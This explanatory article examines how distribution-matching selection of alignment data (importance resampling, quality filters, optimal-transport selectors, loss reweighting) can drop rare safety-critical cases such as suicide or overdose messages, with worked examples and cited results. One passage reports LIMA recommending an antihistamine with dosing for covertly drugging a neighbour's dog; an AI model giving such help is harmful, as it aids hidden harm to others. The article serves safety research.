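# Distribution-matching data selection and the loss of rare safety-critical cases

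## How alignment data is selected, and what a rare safety-critical case is

In distribution-matching data selection, a developer decides what mix of examples a machine-learning model should learn from, then keeps the part of a large collection that most resembles that mix. The technique is general, but it raises a particular worry for alignment data, the prompts and responses from which a language model learns how to treat its users, including when to decline a request. Some of the situations in which a bad answer does the most damage are very rare. A rule that favours typical examples could leave them out, and the finished model might then handle them badly without anyone noticing.

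### From pool to trained model

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Alignment training comes afterwards and usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights using prompts paired with example responses until the model tends to produce similar responses. The second is preference training. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, explains that fine-tuning needs written answers, while preference training needs comparisons between answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one.

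The older route from pairs to a better model, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer, and then rewards the language model for responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, give the loss on a single pair, the number that training drives down, as

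$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training began. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response toward the chosen one.

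Training minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs, so a kind of prompt that supplies one pair in a thousand initially supplies a thousandth of what the model has to learn from. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that training underweights any group of tasks with few pairs, however clean those pairs are.

Selection determines the make-up of the alignment data. The pool is all the examples the developer can choose from, and the budget is how many examples (or tokens, the word fragments that models process) the developer may keep. A selector is any rule that scores, samples or removes examples from the pool. The target distribution is the mix that the developer wants the chosen data to resemble. Developers seldom have that mix in full, so they use a target sample, a limited set of examples that stands in for it. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for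 Instruction Tuning*, assume a target sample of tens to hundreds of examples, while their largest pool holds 5.8 million. In one experiment, the selector kept 326,000 examples from that pool, about one in eighteen.

A typical selector of this sort measures how similar each example in the pool is to each example in the target sample. It then cycles through the target examples, taking the best remaining match for each, until it has used up the budget. Importance resampling instead draws examples at random, with higher odds for those that resemble the target. Many selectors use no target and only score quality or remove duplicates. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a quality filter in OpenAI's safety training that uses a "judge" model with access to the written safety policy to screen candidate examples for supervised fine-tuning and removes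 those with unsafe answers.

### Why developers select

The idea that a small, well-chosen set might be enough owes a lot to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues built the LIMA model by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Across 300 test prompts, human raters found LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43% of the time. The raters also tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52 times as much data. Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people.

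Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training examples involved some toxicity or malevolence, and the researchers wrote careful full or partial refusals for them. The model answered safely on 80% of 30 potentially sensitive test prompts: 6 of the 10 with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but one would expect the model to do worse on the malicious ones. The researchers included the thirteen training examples on purpose, and an automatic selector with the same budget would have kept them only if its rule happened to favour them.

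In another LIMA experiment, adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Small datasets can therefore work well, but the choice of which few examples to keep can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Later developers have generally used much more data than LIMA did. Ivison and colleagues note that popular instruction-tuned models often train on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples. Because the pools of available data have grown too, developers still select from them, usually to reduce costs. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to cut training cost while preserving performance, and reports that its selected subsets outperform the full data. But *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that running a selector can cost more than fine-tuning on everything, often for little or no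 gain. Many of the selectors that Ivison and colleagues tried did worse than random selection, although one similarity-based method did better even after they counted the compute it used.

Label noise is a better reason to filter preference data. Djuhera and colleagues scored five open preference datasets with an independent reward model, which disagreed with the labels on 20 to 30% of pairs in four of them. The reward model can be wrong too, but when the label is wrong, DPO pushes the model toward the worse answer. They also found heavy overlap between two of the datasets. They filtered for quality, dropped pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label, removed duplicates, and then restored some task types that the filters had reduced. The resulting mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset, and a Llama model trained on it averaged 56.0 over 14 benchmarks, against 54.0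 for the larger set. They had attached safety labels to every example but didn't use them for selection, reasoning that such labels do not correlate much with performance after training, although none of the 14 benchmarks measures how a model responds to a dangerous request.

Developers sometimes select data to reduce repetition, which can favour unusual examples. *ALMA* (2024) starts from 5,000 seed prompts and uses a language model to write 100 million more. Drawing from these uniformly would fill the training set with common prompts, so the method groups them into a million clusters by similarity and takes one prompt from each of, say, 50,000 clusters. A prompt in a sparse cluster is then more likely to be selected than one in a crowded cluster. Whether selection helps or hurts rare cases depends on whether the rule matches a target distribution or spreads its choices out.

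### Rare in the pool, in the target or in use

A rare case is an example of a kind that makes up a small share of some distribution, and the term means little unless that distribution is specified. A kind can be rare in the pool because nobody collected much of it. Djuhera and colleagues report that a safety classifier rated 95 to 98% of the examples in their datasets safe, which leaves 2 to 5% for all kinds of unsafe content combined. A kind can also be rare in the target, whatever its share of the pool, or rare among the messages people send in real use.

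Messages that are rare in ordinary use can be missing from one target sample and common in another, as conversations about suicide show. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warns that these figures may change, since detecting such uncommon messages produces false alarms. If a developer draws a target sample of 200 messages at random from ordinary use, there is about a 90% chance that none will contain signs of suicidal thinking. But OpenAI also maintains a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to get them wrong. If the developer used that set as the target, every conversation in it would be about self-harm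 or suicide.

Even if a training set of 10,000 prompts matched real use exactly, OpenAI's estimates imply that it would include only about five with signs of suicidal thinking and one with signs of psychosis or mania. Matching a distribution is therefore a different goal from coverage, the extent to which the chosen data contains enough examples of each kind that matters.

A share also depends on how finely one sorts the data. Yuan and colleagues evaluated OpenAI's models on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use, and the categories are very uneven:

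| Harm category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Illicit | 67.13% |
| Hate | 13.65% |
| Sensitive information | 9.81% |
| Erotic | 9.41% |

These are evaluation prompts, so the table doesn't show what OpenAI trained on, but it gives a fair idea of what users send. "Illicit" seems well represented at two thirds of the total, though the category ranges from general wrongdoing to cybercrime and biological weapons. In the paper's sample training conversation, a user wants to walk out of a shop with stolen earbuds. A selector that matched only the four category shares could fill the illicit quota with shoplifting and keep nothing on pathogens. Yuan and colleagues used a separate set of 620 prompts for biological risk.

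### Frequency and severity

The tail of a distribution consists of all its rare kinds of case. Most are harmless, such as obscure hobbies, odd formatting requests, and questions about minor historical figures. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review research on facts that seldom appear in training text. They find no agreed definition of the tail, and they treat low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for belonging to it. A case is safety-critical if a wrong response could cause serious harm, however often the case occurs.

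Expected harm combines the two notions. It is the number of requests of a given kind, times the chance of a wrong response, times the harm a wrong response does. In an invented example, a million requests include 100,000 cooking questions and 10 medical emergencies. The worst outcome of a cooking question is a spoiled dinner, which counts as one unit of harm, while a wrong answer in a medical emergency counts as 10,000 units.

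| Kind of request | Requests | Error rate | Wrong answers | Harm per wrong answer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 100,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Medical emergency | 10 | 20% | 2 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The ten emergencies carry ten times the expected harm of the 100,000 cooking questions. People will disagree about whether a wrong answer in an emergency is 10,000 times as bad as a spoiled dinner, but the emergencies carry more expected harm as long as it is more than 1,000 times as bad. If the developer retrains on data with more cooking and fewer emergencies, the error rate might halve to 1% on cooking and double to 40% on emergencies. Wrong answers would fall from 2,002 to 1,004, so the new model would look about twice as good by error count, but expected harm would rise from 22,000 units to 41,000.

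Dangerous requests can be hard to identify because they can look almost exactly like routine ones. A dog owner might reasonably ask what will calm a noisy pet at night. Zhou and colleagues gave LIMA a variant of this question, in which the dog belonged to a neighbour and the writer planned to slip something into its food that would "look natural". LIMA recommended an antihistamine, gave dosing guidelines and advised giving the drug with food. Most of that reply would suit an owner who asked openly, but the writer's plan to secretly drug someone else's animal should have changed the answer. Zhou and colleagues found more generally that LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit.

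Current models are far better than LIMA, but the difficulty remains. In August 2026 Transluce, which runs independent evaluations of AI systems, published tests of 77 model variants with simulated users in mental health crises. Newer models had improved considerably when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled when it was less clear, as in creative writing or roleplay about suicide. In a post on context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI likewise calls it a long-term challenge to recognise risk that emerges only over the course of an otherwise ordinary conversation. A selector that sorts by topic or overall similarity may group such a case with similar but harmless ones, making it appear redundant.

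### The argument in four premises

A developer who selects alignment data to match a target may make a model less safe while every routine measurement stays level or improves. The argument for this has four premises, all of them necessary.

1. Selection toward a target leaves fewer cases of the kinds that are rare in that target. The premise concerns the chosen data only, and it refers to rarity in the target, whatever the shares in the pool or in real use.
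2. Some of the lost cases are correct and matter for safety. Selectors also throw out wrong labels, garbled text and needless repeats, and a model is better off without those.
3. Models do not learn the right behaviour in the lost cases from common ones. A model that had seen only blunt malicious requests would, on this premise, still miss the neighbour's dog.
4. Ordinary tests do not reveal the loss. If they did, the developer could find the gap and put the missing examples back before releasing the model.

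## Choosing data that resembles a target

The first premise, that selecting data to resemble a target leaves fewer cases of the kinds that are rare in the target, is partly arithmetic, because a selector's steps determine what share of each kind it keeps. Importance resampling is the easiest selector to analyze this way because its designers proved what it converges to. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) presented a version called DSIR in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. They built it to choose pretraining text from the Pile, an open collection that they split into about 1.6 billion short passages. The same steps work on prompts and responses, and later researchers have run DSIR on fine-tuning data.

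### Importance resampling, step by step

DSIR first turns each example into counts. It lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words, then assigns each entry to one of 10,000 buckets with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string into a number. "Alice is eating" gives five entries, three words and two pairs. Unrelated words sometimes share a bucket, which adds some noise but keeps the method fast. DSIR then uses only the number of entries in each bucket, a list of 10,000 counts called $z$, to represent the example.

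The next step fits two models, one to the target sample and one to the pool. Each is a bag-of-words model, which ignores the order of the entries and has a single probability $\gamma[j]$ for each bucket $j$, equal to that bucket's share of all the counts. The probability of an example is the product over its entries:

$$p(z) = \prod_{j} \gamma_p[j]^{\,z[j]}, \qquad q(z) = \prod_{j} \gamma_q[j]^{\,z[j]}, \qquad w = \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

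Here $p$ is the target model, $q$ is the pool model, and $w$ is the importance weight, which measures how much more likely the example is under the target than in the pool. The weight is a product with one factor for each word. If a message has three words that are twice as common in the target and one that is ten times rarer there, its weight is 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. With a target of formal prose, a single slang word can therefore outweigh several formal ones. Over a long passage the product can become very large or very small, and the resulting variance limits how well the method works.

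DSIR then draws examples without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each weight and keeps the examples with the highest totals, which is equivalent to drawing one example at a time. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took Xie and colleagues 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine, nearly all of it spent computing the weights.

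Their Proposition 1 states that, as the pool grows without limit, the chosen examples have features distributed exactly as in the target. The proof is short. Examples with features $z$ make up a share $q(z)$ of a very large pool, and each has a weight proportional to $p(z)/q(z)$. The chance that a draw has features $z$ is therefore proportional to

$$q(z) \times \frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = p(z)$$

Each kind of example's share of the pool cancels out. A kind that is scarce in the pool but common in the target therefore becomes common in the chosen data, and a kind that is common in the pool but scarce in the target becomes scarce.

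The result assumes that the weights are correct up to a constant factor, that the pool is effectively infinite, and that it contains whatever the target contains. Xie and colleagues expect a web-sized collection to meet the last condition. A developer's pool of alignment data is far smaller, so the developer can't safely make any of these assumptions.

The guarantee also covers features only. Two examples with the same features get the same weight, so the chosen data keeps them in the proportions they had in the pool:

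$$p_{\text{chosen}}(x) = p(z)\, q(x \mid z)$$

Suppose a pool has a thousand questions from owners about calming a dog for every one from somebody who plans to drug a neighbour's dog, and the two kinds use much the same words. DSIR can raise or lower the total number of dog questions, but the ratio between the two kinds will stay near a thousand to one, even if the ratio in the developer's target sample is ten to one. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their features capture only superficial word overlap. They also tried features from a neural network, which should reflect meaning better, but their first version scored slightly lower than the word counts.

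### The gain from matching and the cost of a wrong target

Xie and colleagues tested the method by continuing to pretrain RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 25 million passages chosen to resemble one of eight tasks from computer science, biomedicine, news and reviews. They then fine-tuned the model on that task and measured its F1 score, which balances missed items against false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

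| Source of the extra training text | Average F1 over eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 82.20 |
| Random choice | 82.58 |
| Classifier with a noisy cutoff | 82.88 |
| Collections curated by hand | 83.46 |
| Classifier, top scorers only | 83.65 |
| DSIR | 83.76 |

OpenAI used a classifier with a noisy cutoff to select data for GPT-3, a method Xie and colleagues call heuristic classification. The classifier learns to tell target text from pool text, and the selector keeps passages that score above a threshold, with some randomness added for variety. DSIR beat heuristic classification by 0.9 points and random selection by 1.2 points. These margins are small, and on two of the eight tasks, DSIR's scores had standard deviations of about 3 and 5 points between training runs.

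Choosing the wrong target had a larger effect. Xie and colleagues tried every pairing of target and task, and the worst target for each task lowered F1 by 6% on average. The largest drop was 30%, on a task of detecting extremely partisan news. Data chosen for one computer science task tended to transfer well to other fields, while data chosen for reviews transferred badly. Xie and colleagues suggest that the variety of sources in the computer science selections may explain this.

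A developer who matches alignment data to everyday use has chosen the wrong target for emergencies. The experiment can't show how much this would hurt the model's handling of emergencies, because the F1 scores average over whole tasks and a few unusual items would hardly change them. But it does show that a selector can match its target well and still produce a worse model for a purpose the target didn't represent.

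### Resampling and keeping the top scorers

Many selectors skip the random draw and keep the examples with the highest scores. Xie and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The pool is a long record of flips, 90% heads and 10% tails, and the target is a fair coin. Heads get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and tails get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Keeping the ten flips with the highest weights therefore gives ten tails. Resampling gives a nearly even split. In simulations, its share of heads was six percentage points off even with a pool of 100 flips, three points off with 200, and on target with 500.

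In this example, the top-scoring rule eliminates heads, which make up half of the target. A kind can be common in the target and still disappear because the score measures how distinctive an example is of the target compared with the pool, and the pool already has plenty of heads.

The effect is smaller with real text. Xie and colleagues trained models from scratch on text chosen to resemble Wikipedia and books, then tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Models trained on resampled text averaged 82.3, while those trained on the text with the highest weights averaged 81.4. On the eight narrower tasks in the table, selecting the text that a classifier scored highest came within about a tenth of a point of DSIR, perhaps because diversity matters less when the subject is narrow. Alignment data has to prepare a model for almost anything a user might type, so the GLUE result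 is more relevant to it.

### How a quality filter reweights its own target

Keeping the top scorers is standard practice in pretraining, under the name of quality filtering. The developer picks a small set of good documents, trains a classifier to tell them from the pool, and keeps the fraction of the pool that the classifier rates as most like the good set. Researchers at Apple and Oxford worked out what this does to the target. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from the score that an ideal classifier would give,

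$$s(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ is the target distribution, $q$ is the pool and $r$ is the same ratio as the importance weight. The score rises whenever $r$ rises, so keeping the top scorers means keeping everything with $r$ at or above some threshold $t$. The chosen data is then the pool with the rest cut away. Because $q(x) = p(x)/r(x)$, one can rewrite it in terms of the target:

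$$p_{\text{chosen}}(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge t]\; q(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[r(x) \ge t]}{r(x)}\; p(x)$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exact match to the target would need the same multiplier everywhere. The filter instead multiplies part of the target by zero, and in the part that remains it favours cases that only just cleared the threshold. An invented pool with three kinds of example, filtered at $t = 1$, shows the effect:

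| Kind | Share of pool | Share of target | $r$ | Share after resampling | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 20% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 1.67 | 50% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 3.00 | 30% | 25% |

Kind A makes up a fifth of the target, but the selected data contains none of it. Kind C is the most characteristic of the target, but its share of the selected data is below its target share because the pool contains so little of it.

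Nait Saada and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They filtered a large web collection with several target sets and trained 350-million-parameter models on the results. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. They also measured each model's loss on its target set, meaning how badly it predicted the target's text. For every target except ARC-Easy, that loss fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. For two targets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the target worse than a model trained on the unfiltered collection.

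Researchers sorted one target set, KnowledgePile, into tenths by classifier score to find out where the loss came from. As the filter tightened, the models kept improving on the top-scoring tenth but got sharply worse on the lowest-scoring tenth.

They consider this a benefit. Web text is noisy, so the target documents that look most like it are probably the poorer ones, and the top-scoring tenth lay closer to the benchmark questions. In one experiment they made a target large enough to train on directly, and training on it gave 50.1% accuracy. Filtering the pool toward that target and keeping only the top 1% gave 53.8% under the same training conditions. This is convincing for web text and science questions. In alignment data, though, the low-scoring part of the target would be whatever most resembles the ordinary pool, which would include dangerous requests in everyday words as well as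 noise.

Nait Saada and colleagues also compared the filter with CRISP, an importance-sampling method that groups the pool into clusters and draws from them in the target's proportions. CRISP produced models with lower loss on the target. However, the filter gave better benchmark accuracy when the target was a curated set of instruction data, and CRISP did better only when the target was the benchmark itself. A developer who chooses a selector by benchmark score would therefore often choose the filter, which discards part of the target.

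Such a filter does not reject examples just because they are rare. A type of text that makes up 0.01% of the pool and 0.1% of the target has $r = 10$ and should pass easily. But a real classifier has to estimate $r$ from examples. If its training set contains only one or two examples of a type, they barely affect its decision boundary, and the type's score will depend on which of the more common texts it resembles.

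### Transport from each target example

Later methods mostly compare meanings instead of word counts. They use a neural network to represent each example as a list of numbers, so that similar examples lie close together, and then look for pool examples near the target ones. *TSDS* (Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas, 2024) uses optimal transport, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the smallest total movement needed to turn one into the other. Each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance. Each of the $M$ target examples starts with $1/M$ of the total probability, and the method moves this probability onto pool examples.

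Minimising distance alone would give each target example's whole share to its nearest match in the pool, so Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards spreading it out. In the simplest version, each target example divides its share equally among its $K$ nearest neighbours, where $K$ depends on how much weight the developer gives to diversity. The method then samples training examples from the resulting probabilities. A refinement gives less probability to examples in dense clusters, so that a text with many near-copies is not over-represented. When selecting 1% of the pool, the method beat the best earlier selector by an average of 1.5 F1 points across three tasks and two models.

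This design protects any rare case that makes it into the target sample. The three target samples had 9, 81 and 285 examples. In the sample of 81, each example directed 1/81 of the probability, about 1.2%, to its own neighbourhood, however thinly populated that part of the pool was. A kind of case with no example in the sample can be selected only as a neighbour of something else.

Small changes to the algorithm can remove the protection. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) show in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* that many selectors approximately minimise the distance between the chosen data and the target sample. They propose a variant of optimal transport that relaxes the requirement to move every share in full, which lets the method "ignore" outliers. That makes sense if the outliers are mistakes, but the only overdose message in a target sample might be an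 outlier too. Another algorithm in their comparison scores each pool example by its similarity to the closest target example and keeps the top scorers, so its whole selection can cluster around a few target examples that have many close matches. It had the highest loss of the algorithms they compared on three of five tasks.

Nayak and colleagues also tested whether training on examples closer to the target gives better results. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target sample and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each. When they measured distance by gradients, which describe how each example would change the model's weights, nearer bands reliably gave a lower loss on the target. With two measures that need less computation, based on the numbers a network assigns to the text, the relationship was weak, and sometimes the farthest band did best. Random subsets often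 matched or beat popular selectors, especially when more examples were selected. Random selection also keeps every kind of example at roughly its share of the pool, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the target, which is an advantage that average scores don't measure.

### Pulling toward safe examples and pushing away from harmful ones

Safety researchers have applied transport directly to the problem that fine-tuning can wear away a model's refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, introduce Safety Optimal Transport, which learns a weight for each training example by minimising

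$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{OT}(P_w, Q) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{OT}(P_w, M)$$

Here $P_w$ is the weighted training data, $Q$ is a set of trusted examples, $M$ is a set of harmful ones, and OT is the transport distance. The first term pulls the data toward the trusted set, and the second pushes it away from the harmful set. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.5, balances the two. The method then keeps the examples with the largest weights.

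In their main experiments the training data had 5,000 examples, of which they had made 10% harmful. The trusted set had 50 examples from the same task, the harmful set had 5,000, and the selector kept 4,000. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general instruction data, another model rated how harmful its answers were:

| Training data | Harmfulness score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.426 |
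| Random 80% | 0.360 |
| DSIR | 0.235 |
| Safety Optimal Transport | 0.197 |
| Safety Optimal Transport, general trusted set | 0.543 |

Both matching methods made the model considerably safer, the opposite of what we would expect if they discarded rare safety-critical cases. However, the experiment mostly doesn't test for that loss. A tenth of the data was harmful by design, so a selector could do well by removing a large and fairly recognisable block.

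The last row is more relevant to the worry. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 50 task-specific examples with safe examples from a general dataset, the model became more harmful than with no selection at all. The trusted examples were still safe, but they no longer represented the task. DSIR also reduced accuracy on a news-classification task from 87.6% to 75.7%. Random selection kept 86.4%, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the drop, and DSIR evidently removed examples needed for the task.

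The push might remove good examples as well as bad ones. An example with a careful refusal of a request for poison contains the same request as one with a harmful answer. Whether the example with the refusal is kept depends on how far the response shifts its position in the model's internal representation. Wang and colleagues warn that the weights may be misleading when the harmful set lacks some type of harm.

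### Matching the set as a whole, or the model itself

The methods so far mostly score each example or assign it a probability separately. In *Matched Data, Better Models*, Das, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) choose the set as a whole, using images with captions. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each example by a few active features from a large vocabulary, and estimate how common each feature is in the target. Their method, Submodular Distribution Matching (SDM), then looks for a subset with similar frequencies. "Submodular" means that returns diminish, so the hundredth example with a given feature adds less than the first. In principle this helps rare kinds of examples if the target includes them, because once the common features have reached their share, an example with an underrepresented feature adds more. On a standard benchmark for filtering image data, SDM came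 within 1% of the best results using less than a fifth of the leading method's computing time.

The target can also be the model's own output distribution. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) introduce GRAPE, a method that collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the untuned model assigns the highest probability. On coding and reasoning problems, models trained this way scored up to 13.8 points higher than models trained on answers from the strongest model in the study, and up to 17.3 points higher than models trained on three times as many responses.

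GRAPE keeps the set of instructions fixed, so it cannot remove a rare prompt, but it can remove a rare kind of response. In the reasoning experiments, the researchers first filtered the responses for correct answers, so every remaining candidate was a reasonable choice. A request for help with a dangerous plan seldom has a known correct answer to filter against. If the untuned model assigns a higher probability to a fluent, compliant reply than to a question about what the user intends, GRAPE will choose the compliant reply unless someone has already removed it. The prompt would still count toward coverage, but it would be paired with a response that teaches the wrong behavior.

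### Matching the whole pool

All these methods choose data to match a target outside the pool. A developer who only wants a smaller version of the same data can match the pool itself. A random sample does this on average, so a type of example that makes up 0.05% of the pool will make up about 0.05% of the sample.

Methods meant to improve on random selection can introduce a bias against unusual examples. In *Feature Distribution Matching by Optimal Transport for Effective and Robust Coreset Selection*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the subset of an image collection whose features best match the whole. To make this tractable, they represent each class by the average of its members and keep the images closest to those averages, as measured by optimal transport. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, training on a tenth of the data chosen this way gave 80.3%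 accuracy, against 77.5% for a random tenth. But a set of typical images can match the average while losing almost all of the original spread. Xiao and colleagues credit the method's robustness to its removal of samples far from the distribution, which would also remove unusual but correct images.

Preserving the pool's proportions is also a questionable goal in itself, since those proportions reflect how people gathered the data. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) argues that selection should favor whatever is most useful for learning and need not preserve the source distribution. The paper includes SDM among the selectors it tests on images.

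### Five hundred cases in a million

A hypothetical case makes the different rules easier to compare. Suppose a pool of 1,000,000 examples contains 500 (0.05%) of a single kind, such as messages that mention an overdose in passing, and the selection budget is 10,000 examples. Suppose also that the selector recognises this kind perfectly, which is a generous assumption.

Random selection gives every example a 1 in 100 chance, so it keeps about 5 of the 500. If the developer instead matches a target in which this kind of example makes up 0.005%, a tenth of its share of the pool, its importance weight is 0.1. Each example's chance falls to 1 in 1,000, and the expected number selected is 0.5. The probability that none is selected is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. If this kind makes up 1% of the target, its weight is 20 and the expected number is about 100.

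| Rule | Expected number kept | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5 | 0.7% |
| Resampling, target share 0.005% | 0.5 | 61% |
| Resampling, target share 1% | about 100 | practically zero |
| Top scoring, all 500 below the cutoff | 0 | 100% |
| Top scoring, all 500 above the cutoff | 500 | 0% |

The figure of 100 is slightly too high for a method like DSIR, which can select each example only once. This lowers the expected number to about 91. The difference arises because Proposition 1 assumes an infinite pool, while a real pool is finite. The gap would be larger for a target with a 10% share, which would require 1,000 examples from a pool that has only 500.

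For a given kind of case, resampling keeps roughly the budget times the kind's share of the target, and random choice keeps the budget times its share of the pool. So matching keeps fewer of these cases than random choice when the kind is rarer in the target than in the pool, and more when it is more common in the target. The first premise should therefore be reworded to refer to rarity relative to the pool, not rarity in the target alone. A kind that makes up 1% of the target is rare by most standards, yet matching multiplies its share of the data by about twenty.

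Compared with training on the whole pool, selection reduces the number of cases even when it raises their share of the data. In the favourable example, the number falls from 500 to 91 while the share rises from 0.05% to 0.9%. How much this reduction matters depends on whether a model learns a behaviour from the number of examples or from their share of the training data.

Keeping only the highest-scoring examples turns these gradual changes into all-or-nothing ones. If the cutoff admits only 1% of the pool, a kind of example with a weight of 0.1 will almost certainly fall below it, while one with a weight of 20 may pass in full. When examples of the same kind vary, the plainest may pass and the ambiguous ones fail, so the number kept would look adequate even though the hardest cases were gone.

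In practice, the selector works from a sample of the target, and even a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of missing a kind of example that occurs once in 5,000. If the selector chooses 10,000 examples, a perfect match to the target would include two of that kind. A selector that matches the sample's proportions will usually include none. About 16% of the time, the sample will contain exactly one, and the selector will then include ten, five times too many. These errors cancel out over many samples, but a developer generally draws only one. The sample would need about 15,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including the kind, while the target samples in the transport experiments had between 9 and 285.

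In practice, this result is somewhat weaker, because selectors compare features rather than labelled kinds of example. An overdose message shares most of its words with other messages about medicine or distress, so it may be selected too. But comparing features can also make the loss worse. In a version of DSIR that used single words as features, Xie and colleagues often found words that never occurred in the target sample. Any example containing one would have had a weight of zero, so they gave every word a tiny minimum probability. Even so, such a word still lowers an example's weight a great deal.

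The first premise therefore holds, compared with random selection, when a kind of case is less well represented in the target than in the pool. This is likely when a developer models the target on everyday use but the pool includes data collected specifically for safety, such as conversations from tests in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. It is also likely when the target sample is small and random, or when the selection rule keeps only the top-scoring examples and the dangerous cases look ordinary.

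Matching selects more of the rare cases, instead of dropping them, when the developer includes them in the target. Xie and colleagues suggest using DSIR to find more data on underrepresented groups, and a developer could do the same for overdoses by assembling a few dozen varied examples and searching the pool for more. The method will then find cases similar to those the developer had already thought of.

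## Importance weights and their limits

A developer who worries about losing rare cases could keep the whole pool and change how much each example counts. DSIR uses importance weights to decide which examples to keep, but developers can instead apply the same weights to the training loss. This keeps cases that a selector would have dropped. It works less well when those cases are very few, and it doesn't help with kinds of cases missing from the pool.

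### Weighting, repeating and deleting

Suppose a pool has 1,000 examples, 10 of which mention an overdose, and the developer wants those 10 to make up 50.5% of the training mix. Each overdose example then has an importance weight of 0.505/0.01 = 50.5, and each of the other 990 has a weight of 0.495/0.99 = 0.5. The developer can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or draw examples with probability proportional to their weights, so that each overdose example comes up about 50 times in 1,000 draws. Deleting all but ten of the other examples would give nearly the same mix with 20 examples. Selection is weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1, as *DataFlex* (2026) notes in its review of weighting methods.

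These methods produce almost the same average loss, but they train the network differently. Deletion throws away 980 ordinary examples. Loss weights and repeated draws differ in how noisy they make training, because a network learns from small random batches. With loss weights, about 72% of batches of 32 drawn evenly from this pool would contain no overdose message, and in the rest, each overdose message would count 101 times as much as an ordinary one.

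*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the gradient noise produced by repeated drawing and by loss weighting. If a group has share $a$ of the target and share $f$ of the pool, its contribution to the noise scales with $a$ under repeated drawing and with $a^2/f$ under loss weighting. For the overdose messages, those figures are about 0.5 and 25.5. The paper also describes a toy model whose loss has two valleys, the deeper of which belongs to a group with 60% of the population but only 10% of the data. Training that began near the bottom of the deeper valley stayed there under repeated drawing but jumped to the shallower one within a few steps under loss weighting.

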